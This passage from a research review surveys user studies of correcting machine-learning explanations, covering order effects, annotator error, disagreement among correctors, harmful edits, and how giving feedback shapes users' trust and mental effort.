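| Wrong, second experiment | 0.19 | 0.69 |

People greatly improved the wrong boxes and made the right ones somewhat worse. Over all the images, the average rose from 0.65 to 0.76 in the first experiment and from 0.68 to 0.78 in the second. Whether corrections help on balance therefore depends on how good the explanations already are. Suppose a share a of the boxes is right and people respond as they did in the first experiment. Their corrections raise the average only if

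0.80a + 0.69(1 − a) > a + 0.125(1 − a)

These corrections improve the model's explanations on average as long as *a*, the share of boxes the model places exactly right, is below about 0.74. Above that, they would make the explanations worse. The same problem arises with database queries, where users correcting an accurate parser can break more queries than they fix.

Much of the damage to correct boxes may come from small slips in placing them. Moving a perfect box sideways by a tenth of its width and up by a tenth of its height reduces the overlap to 0.81, and the instructions were to move any box that could be even slightly better placed. Such slips can still matter in training. If a program turned the box into a mask by marking everything outside it as irrelevant, training with an overlap of 0.80 would penalise the model for using a fifth of the correct region.

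Deference to the model seems to have been modest. Pesenti and colleagues also measured how far each person's final box overlapped with the model's. The overlap was 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. It would have been 0.13 and 0.19 if people had moved every wrong box exactly onto the face. The difference is what we would expect if people had confirmed about 6% and 15% of the wrong boxes and placed the rest perfectly. These percentages are rough, because a badly placed box can also overlap with the model's by accident.

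A partly correct explanation may be harder to correct than a completely wrong one. In a pilot with 19 people, the overlap on difficult images was 0.41 when the model's box covered a quarter of the face and 0.63 when it missed the face. A second pilot, with 20 people and different images, found no such difference (0.65 and 0.64).

### Early and late mistakes

The experiments mainly tested whether the order of the model's mistakes affects people's corrections. In the first experiment, one group saw most of the wrong boxes in the first half of the session, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly. The average overlap with the face was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75, respectively.

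The order of the mistakes made a small difference on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. The overlap with the model's box was 0.19 for people who had seen most of the mistakes early and 0.24 for the other two groups. Early mistakes apparently made people a little less willing to accept the model's suggestion when they were unsure.

The second experiment tested whether an impression carries over from one session to the next. In the first session, the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the program supposedly updated the model with users' feedback. The second session was identical for everyone. The average overlap with the face was 0.78 in all three groups, and participants' agreement with the model was nearly the same (0.63, 0.62 and 0.61).

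Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning, as long as users know when the model has changed. They suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update. However, every participant in the second experiment was told about the update, so the results do not show what happens when users are not told.

The task was also easier to judge than many real ones, because every photograph contained one face with one correct location, and finding it took no special knowledge. A user who corrects an attribution map has to decide which parts of an image should matter, and experts would sometimes disagree about that. No model learned from the corrections, so the experiments did not measure how much an overlap of 0.76 would improve one.

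An earlier study, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), found a stronger effect of order. Students used a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects. With it, they checked whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. The analysis covered 110 students.

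Students who began with the rules the tool handled well made significantly more mistakes, which suggests that a good first impression led them to rely on it too much. Those who began with its weaknesses made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it could do. This effect, in which an early impression or suggestion pulls later judgements towards it, is called anchoring. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes. Half of the students also saw explanations, such as the video segments behind each answer, but these made no significant difference to the number of mistakes.

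In both studies, early mistakes made people rely on the system less. The effect was much smaller with the boxes, probably because the studies were designed differently. The students chose their own searches and could not correct the tool's output. They had to open and watch videos to check an answer, so accepting it saved them a lot of work. In the face task, the evidence and the explanation were in the same small picture, and people had to respond to each one. A radiologist who must compare a heatmap with a patient's earlier scans is in a position more like the students'.

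### Annotators who don't know the answer

Many corrections require knowledge that the user may not have. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) describes an experiment in which 36 online workers judged whether people in census records earned more than $80,000 a year. A third of the workers saw only the person's profile, a third also saw the model's prediction, and the rest saw both plus a bar chart of the features behind the prediction. Each worker answered 20 questions for a model that had just begun training and 20 for one already trained on about 200 labels.

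The questions were those on which the model was least certain. The table shows how often the workers' answers matched the census:

| What the workers saw | New model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Profile and prediction | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 55.0% |

Explanations affected workers differently, which the averages don't show. Before the main task, every worker answered 20 practice questions, which measured how much they knew. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the explanation helped workers who had done well in practice give better answers, but it made those who had done badly more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. The effect was statistically significant, but each group had only 12 workers.

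The right-hand column shows a problem with the way many loops select their questions. As the model improved, the cases it was still uncertain about were also hard for people. Their answers were right little more than half the time, so training on them changed the models' accuracy on test data by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data very well, matched the census on only 75% of the questions for the new model.

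Expertise in the subject or in AI does not fully protect people from being misled. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a study in which AI experts and novices both placed unwarranted faith in numbers. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had property professionals estimate the listing prices of German apartments, and found that explanations changed how people weighed the available information. People tended to accept what fitted their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could persist and build up. In a long correction loop, a user might absorb a mistake from the model's explanations and later approve it.

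Users can also rely on an explanation too little. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) lists biases that cause this, such as giving bad news about a system more weight than equally strong good news. A user with this bias would tend to "correct" explanations that were right.

### What people write when nobody restricts them

The workers who saw explanations could also comment on them in their own words. They wrote 258 comments, of which 45% contained nothing a program could use, such as a bare statement of agreement. The other 142 fell into six groups:

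| Subject of the comment | Number |
|---|---|
| How much a feature should count | 81 |
| Removing or adding a feature, or reversing its effect | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing features | 12 |
| Combinations of features | 10 |
| How the features add up to a decision | 6 |
| Changes in the explanation over time | 5 |

Teso and Kersting's counterexamples can express only one kind of correction, that a feature is irrelevant. At most a fifth of the usable comments were of that kind. Most people wanted a feature to count for more or less but did not say by how much. They usually mentioned only one feature per comment, so leaving a feature out did not mean they approved of it.

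Some comments came from misreading the chart. One worker objected that the model had predicted a low income although all the information pointed to a high one. The prediction started from a baseline reflecting that most people earn less than $80,000, which the chart showed as a separate bar. A program that acted on this comment would have tried to fix a mistake the model had not made.

### When the correctors disagree

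Careful people who know the subject can still give conflicting corrections. Kulesza and colleagues measured this while preparing AutoCoder, the program that labels interview transcripts. Two of the researchers agreed on a set of codes, practised on short passages, and then each coded a full transcript. They agreed on 81% of all the codes that either had assigned. Even a classifier that had learned one researcher's codes perfectly would therefore look wrong to the other fairly often.

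When experts' masks disagree, one option is to average them. In Ross and colleagues' penalty, the mask value A multiplies the gradient and the product is squared. If two of three experts mark a pixel, A is 2/3 and the pixel gets (2/3)², or about 44%, of the full penalty. If only one marks it, it gets about 11%. The model can then keep using a disputed pixel if that pixel is useful enough. But averaging treats disagreement as uncertainty about a single right answer, and sometimes the experts want different things.

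Several of the workers' comments on the income model were of this sort. One questioned why being female should count against a prediction of high income. Gender does help predict income in census data, so the worker was probably making a point about fairness rather than accuracy. *Explainable Active Learning* notes that people differ widely on whether it is fair to use such a feature, and adding more annotators would not settle that question.

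### Sensible edits that make predictions worse

A correction can also match how people think about a subject and still harm the model. Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues found this in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), which studied YourNews, a website that recommended news articles. For each topic, YourNews kept a profile of up to 100 keywords from the articles a person had read and ranked new articles by their similarity to the profile. Users could see, remove, restore and add keywords, and the recommendations changed immediately.

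Ten graduate students acted as analysts, collecting reports on school security and food contamination. Each used an editable profile for one topic and a hidden, automatic one for the other. Of the items they collected, 75% were relevant with the editable profile and 87% with the automatic one. They also missed more of the main events when they used the editable profile. On food contamination, they covered 60% of the events with it and 75% with the automatic one.

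The people who edited most had the worst recommendations. One student removed 15 keywords and added one, and on average 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant. For the two students who had an editable profile on the same topic but changed nothing, the figures were 94% and 100%. This pattern alone does not prove that the edits caused the poor recommendations, since poor recommendations also give people a reason to edit. The comparison with the automatic profiles is better evidence, though it involves only ten people.

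Ahn and colleagues also suggest that students may have deleted some keywords to get rid of stories they had already read, which the site kept recommending. The scores counted a repeated story as relevant, so these edits could count as harmful even when they did what the student wanted. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Waern in which editing improved bad profiles but usually harmed good ones, much as people improved incorrect boxes but spoiled some of the correct ones.

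In the AutoCoder test, many of the participants' changes did more harm than good in the three versions that brought no significant improvement. AutoCoder gave a high weight to any feature that a user added, so one poorly chosen word could affect many predictions. Participants' remarks to Kulesza and colleagues also show that some decisions had little to do with the text. One participant followed the program's confidence chart whenever they were unsure, and another felt obliged to agree with the program. A third wanted to equalise the bars showing how often each code occurred, which favoured some codes over others for no good reason.

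### Making unreliable corrections safer

The simplest protection against wrong corrections is to give every correction less weight. In Stumpf and colleagues' email experiments, using the students' suggestions loosely worked better than treating them as strict rules. But this also weakens the corrections that are right. This approach works best when the data contain enough evidence to tell right corrections from wrong ones, as they do for an ordinary bad keyword but not for a shortcut that fits every label.

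An undo button helps only if users notice that an edit has done harm. The YourNews students could restore a deleted keyword with one click and saw the new recommendations at once, but their results were still worse. Ahn and colleagues think the students could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. The students rated the editable version at least as highly as the automatic one.

Asking several people removes some errors. If each of three people is right with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

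q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If three users are each right with probability 0.8 and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right with probability of about 0.90. For the workers who saw explanations of the income model, voting would raise accuracy from 63% to 69% for the new model, but only from 55% to 57% for the trained one. Voting therefore helps least on the hard cases that the selection procedure tends to pick. It helps even less if everyone sees the same misleading explanation and makes the same mistake. In the FIND experiment on abusive language, majority votes still left the biased features switched on.

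Users could instead say how confident they are in each correction, and the program could give the confident ones more weight. But in Nourani and colleagues' study, when the students predicted what the video tool would find in new images after using it, about 60% of their predictions were right whether or not they had seen explanations. Those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident. Weighting corrections by confidence could therefore let explanations increase people's influence on the model without improving their judgement.

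Ratings of explanations may be more useful. Workers in the income experiment rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones. They also seemed to rate explanations higher when they wrongly rejected a prediction than when they rightly rejected one, although this difference was not statistically significant. A program could treat a high rating as a reason to doubt a rejection.

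Another approach is to change what people see before they decide. *Explainable Active Learning* suggests asking them for their own judgement first, or showing only part of the explanation. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) reviews some evidence for this. In one study, people relied too much on the model's stated confidence when they saw it by itself before answering, but not when they saw it afterwards. In another, charts of feature importance anchored people's judgements, but explanations based on similar examples did not. For the face task, this approach would mean asking people to draw a box before seeing the model's. The drawback is that they would have to draw one for every image, even when a single click would have been enough.

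### Testing an edit on held-out data

A program can also test each correction before accepting it, by applying it and measuring the model's accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. Given enough examples, this should catch edits like the worst ones in YourNews, but a personal classifier usually has too few. EluciDebug users labelled an average of 47 messages in half an hour. Even if all of them were used for testing, each message would change the measured accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while the average action in that experiment changed the F1 score by only 0.34 points. A test that small can detect a disastrous edit or the combined effect of many edits, but not the effect of a typical single edit.

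The test can give the wrong answer when a model relies on a shortcut, because held-out examples with the same shortcut favour the uncorrected model. On Decoy MNIST images whose patches match their digits, removing the shortcut would probably lower accuracy from 99.6% to about 96%, so the program would reject the correction that the network needs. Avoiding this requires held-out examples that break the pattern, such as ones in which someone has altered the marked region. In that case the user's correction determines both the edit and the test, so the test can show whether the model still depends on the region, but not whether the user was right to call it irrelevant.

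### Corrections from another model

Researchers have also begun to use models to give the feedback. In *InterFeedback* (2025), a strong model such as GPT-4o replaces the person and responds to another model's wrong answers. Its feedback either only marks the answer as wrong or also includes a detailed explanation. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model through conversations with a teacher that has information the learner lacks. The model also learns to predict the teacher's criticisms, and can then correct itself without a teacher. Training on mathematics problems also improved how well it learned from feedback on programming, puzzles and mazes. Leading models without this training struggled to use corrections on hard reasoning problems, so even an accurate correction may achieve little.

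A machine does not tire and can comment on every example, which would remove many slips and much of the cost. But both methods correct answers rather than explanations, and rely on tasks whose answers a program can check. InterFeedback requests a comment only after finding that the answer is wrong, so a model that is right for the wrong reasons would receive no correction.

A second model could instead check users' corrections, for example by flagging those that look implausible. To do this well, it must have learned something about the subject that the first model has not. If both learned from similar data, they may share the same shortcut, and the second model would then rate the most important corrections as the least plausible. A general-purpose model might have learned that a coloured patch beside a mole has nothing to do with cancer, but it is less likely to have learned that the agar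 in one laboratory's photographs reflects light differently around infected leaves.

### Honouring a correction or overruling it

Averaging, voting and held-out tests override some corrections. This conflicts with the principle of explanatory debugging that a system should always honour users' corrections, and it may discourage users from giving more.

The conflict is easier to handle if we separate what the user wants from how the model should achieve it. Alice, the engineer, decides which messages belong in her hockey folder, so no test can prove her wrong about that, but she may be wrong that the word "game" is a good way to find them. A program could therefore treat her labels as final and her keywords as suggestions. When an edit makes the model misfile messages she has already labelled, the program could show her those messages and ask whether to keep the edit. She would then be judging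 messages, which she knows how to do, instead of overall accuracy, which the YourNews students apparently could not judge. *Explainable Active Learning* similarly suggests that a system could ask people to confirm their earlier feedback.

This division does not work for every correction. If a bank's staff tell a model to ignore gender, they are stating a requirement, even though it looks like advice about a feature. The edit may make predictions less accurate, in which case a program that tested it on held-out data would reject it. The same program would be right to reject a keyword that reduced a spam filter's accuracy by the same amount. Only the user's reason distinguishes the two cases, so the program has to ask for it.

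## What does correcting a model do to the user's trust and effort?

People form an opinion of a model while they correct it, and that opinion affects whether they rely on it later. Teso and Kersting made trust a central argument for explanatory interactive learning. They argue that active learning does not build trust, because users mostly see examples the model is likely to get wrong. If the model also shows its reasons, users can see whether those reasons improve and trust the model accordingly. Researchers call trust calibrated when it is high for good models and low for bad ones, so a fall in trust is an improvement only if the model deserved less.

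### Seventeen students watch a model learn

Teso and Kersting tested this idea with a questionnaire for 17 students on an introductory deep-learning course. A program supposedly learned to classify black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. The students knew the correct rule, that both top corners had to be white. They watched three sessions of five images each. The predictions were the same in every session, wrong for the first three images and right for the last two. The first session had no explanations, while the other two marked the two most important pixels in each image. In the second session, the marks settled on the top corners from the fourth image onwards, but in the third they never did.

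| Students answering yes | No explanations | Explanations reach the rule | Explanations do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

On the second question, the percentages stand for 6, 11 and 2 students. Because the same students answered each time, a fair test counts how many changed their answers. Even if five students switched to yes after seeing good explanations and none switched to no, chance would produce a result that one-sided one time in sixteen, which misses the usual threshold of one in twenty. The fall from 11 to 2 passes the same test whatever the individual answers were. The study is therefore good evidence that people trust a model less when its reasons look wrong than when they look right, but weak evidence that good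 explanations increase trust compared with no explanations.

Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study for 106 people and randomly assigned each person to one kind of session. The model's accuracy rose to 100% over 30 images. Once the model was accurate, people trusted it even without explanations, but correct predictions did not make up for explanations that came to show a wrong rule. Correct explanations could also increase trust early on, while the model was still often wrong.

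Participants in both studies only watched, and the researchers had scripted the explanations. With a real model, the same reaction could lead people to trust a misleading attribution map.

### A weak model and a stronger one

In the income experiment in *Explainable Active Learning*, workers taught two real models, one new and one already trained, and then rated their trust in each on a five-point scale.

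Workers who saw only the personal profiles rated their trust in the new model at 3.1 and in the trained one at about 3.0, although the new model was right about 67% of the time by the end of the task and the trained one about 80%. Workers who also saw predictions and explanations rated their trust at 2.4 and 3.0. Explanations made trust better reflect the models' quality by lowering trust in the weaker model, while trust in the stronger model was about the same with and without them. The effect was statistically significant, but the groups were small, so its size is uncertain.

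### Correcting boxes around faces

Giving feedback can also change trust when the model stays the same. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes that a program had supposedly drawn around faces. One group only said whether the boxes were right. The other also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the program learned from this between rounds. In fact, the researchers had prepared every box in advance. Everyone saw 18 mistakes, but these became rarer, became more common or stayed at the same rate over the rounds, depending on the condition.

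In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation. The researchers had expected people to trust the program more if it seemed to improve after their corrections. They suggest that people remembered the mistakes better because they spent more time on them than on correct pictures, which they could approve quickly.

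The people who corrected boxes also believed the program was learning from them, so the two groups differed in two ways. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In their first experiment, 107 people saw a program that was right 80% of the time in every round. Half corrected boxes and half only judged them, and within each half some believed the program was updating and some did not. After each round they estimated its accuracy. At the end they rated how it had changed and how much they agreed with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably".

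Believing that the program was updating made no significant difference to any of these measures. People who corrected boxes viewed the change in the program's accuracy more negatively. The paper's abstract also reports lower trust and lower perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment, although the difference in perceived accuracy came close. The experiment reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication. The evidence that correcting boxes reduces trust still comes mainly from the earlier study.

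### Choosing topic words

The other two experiments used a task closer to explanatory interactive learning. A naive Bayes classifier decided whether passages came from a history or a computer-science textbook and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. Participants either gave no feedback, corrected the prediction and rated the words, or did both and edited the list. Honeycutt and colleagues had reversed the influence of three words so that participants would have something to correct. For example, "hardware" counted towards history. Accuracy was again 80% throughout, and the participants' edits did not change the classifier.

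In the second experiment, with 144 online workers, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words. The third experiment repeated this with 94 computer-science students and varied the order of the passages, with the same result. In both, participants in every group thought the classifier had become more accurate over the three rounds, although it had not. In the face experiment, participants had thought the classifier was getting worse.

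Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it draws attention to an obvious failure. People can reasonably disagree about the five most relevant words, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the classifier to think as they do. But the experiments did not isolate subjectivity, because the word list explained the prediction, while the box was the prediction itself. Trust did not fall in the text experiments, but that does not mean it was well calibrated, since people thought the model had improved when it had not.

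### Explanations without feedback, and feedback without explanations

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback independently. Their participants reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had labelled as being about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted. A third of the participants could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third told the classifier which three words it should use. The classifier was right on 15 of the 20 emails in the first experiment, which had 178 participants, and on 18 in the second, which had 180. The researchers applied the feedback only after the sessions, so any effect of feedback on trust or frustration came from giving it and not from better predictions.

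This is the share of people who said they would be frustrated using the weaker classifier:

| | No feedback | Labels | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People who saw the explanations but could not respond were the most frustrated. However, explanations increased frustration at least as much among people who could respond, so being unable to respond was not the main reason for the frustration. Participants' comments suggest that they were annoyed because the explanations showed how poor the classifier was.

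Trust also fell with explanations and rose with feedback. The fall was reasonable, since the classifier was wrong on a quarter of the emails and often relied on odd words. But everyone used the same classifier, so a feedback button can raise people's trust without giving them a reason for it. Honeycutt and colleagues mention a similar result for a system that recommended research papers, whose users found the same recommendations more relevant when they could adjust the settings.

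With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. Asking people which words were important without showing them which words the classifier used reduced trust, compared with offering neither explanations nor feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people dislike giving detailed help when they can't see why it is needed.

One of their results does not fit the subjectivity account. Naming words for the weaker classifier made people think it was less accurate than giving no feedback did, even though choosing words is also partly a matter of opinion. The same people were more willing to trust it. Perceived accuracy and trust can evidently move in opposite directions, so a study that measures only one can be misleading.

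### Trusting less without judging better

Researchers can tell lower trust from better-calibrated trust by looking at what people do when they disagree with a model. In both cases, people should reject more of its bad advice. But people who simply trust the model less should also reject more of its good advice, while people whose judgement has improved should accept more of it.

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, measured both with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's prediction with ten highlighted words, and then gave a final answer. The model was right on 80% of the reviews. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants practised correcting the highlights on eight others and learned after each one whether the prediction was right and which corrections they had missed. These are the averages for those who practised:

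| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |

People came to rely on the model less without getting better at recognising its mistakes. If practice had improved their judgement, both of the first two figures should have risen. People also had too little confidence in the model from the start. Across all groups, they estimated that it was right on about 5.8 of every ten reviews, when it was right on 8.

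The practice may not have caused the decline, because the changes did not differ significantly from those in a control group that saw the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks. The choice of practice examples may also have mattered, since the model was wrong on half of them, compared with a fifth of the test reviews. A correction loop that selects difficult examples could have the same effect. He and colleagues also varied the order of the practice examples but found no significant differences.

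### The time and mental effort of a correction

How long a correction takes depends on what the user has to do. Kulesza and colleagues' participants averaged about 17 seconds per action with EluciDebug, compared with ten for those who only labelled. Each correction to TeachMe took nearly a minute and a half, including the time to read its arguments. Teso and Kersting cite earlier work in which annotators found reasons easy to give, sometimes easier than labels. This is most plausible when the reason is visible in the text and the category is hard to decide.

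Smith-Renner and colleagues compared labels and important words as feedback on the same 20 emails. Labels raised the weaker classifier's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points on average, and words raised it by 9.7. If accuracy kept rising in proportion to time spent, words would be the better use of people's time only if they took less than about 1.4 times as long per email as labels. They probably take longer than that, because people have to choose three words and a category instead of clicking one label. The better classifier gained little from either kind of feedback, with labels adding 0.7 points and words 1.4.

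For both classifiers, feedback helped about as much whether or not people saw the classifier's explanation. Teso and Kersting had suggested that explanations would improve feedback by directing the user's attention, but in this task people could name useful hockey and baseball words without help.

Reading explanations also takes mental effort. In the income experiment, workers rated their workload on a five-point scale:

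| What the workers saw | New model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Profile and prediction | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 3.0 | 3.1 |

More than half of the increase came with the prediction alone. Explanations added to the workload only of workers who knew something about AI, perhaps because they examined the charts more carefully. Satisfaction fell from 4.2 to 3.3 for both models when workers saw explanations, but the drop was significant only among those who said they did not enjoy demanding thought. Splitting groups of twelve this way leaves very few people in each comparison. Participants in He and colleagues' study likewise reported high mental demand and effort when they corrected highlights, but little frustration.

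Explanations can also make a task easier. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a study of people working with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. When people received explanations, average mental demand fell from about 65 to 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and effort fell too, though practice may account for part of this. Those explanations helped with a task people already had to do, whereas checking explanations in a correction loop is an extra task. The benefit can still justify the extra work, and *Explainable Active Learning* cites EluciDebug as a case where it did.

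### When corrections seem to have no effect

Users may stop correcting a model if their corrections seem to change nothing. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people became frustrated and unsure what to do next when they could not see what their feedback had done. In one of these studies, people were more frustrated when their feedback seemed to be ignored than when they had no way to give feedback.

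The model in the income experiment learned from the workers' labels but not from their written comments. Some workers still kept commenting on the same feature from one question to the next, at least for a while, trying to bring its weight into the range they had in mind. A program that treated each comment as a new instruction could easily overcorrect.

Other users may assume that their corrections have worked. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, 82% of the people who had given feedback expected the classifier to correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. So did 53% of those who had given none, some of whom reasoned that such programs learn from their own mistakes. People with these expectations might not check whether a correction had any effect.

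None of these experiments shows how long users would keep correcting a model voluntarily. The online workers were paid to finish a fixed number of items, and in Honeycutt and colleagues' studies people had to respond to every item. Outside an experiment, most feedback is optional, and people who give it have usually noticed a mistake that matters to them. They may be more patient than paid workers, or they may give up after two corrections have no effect.
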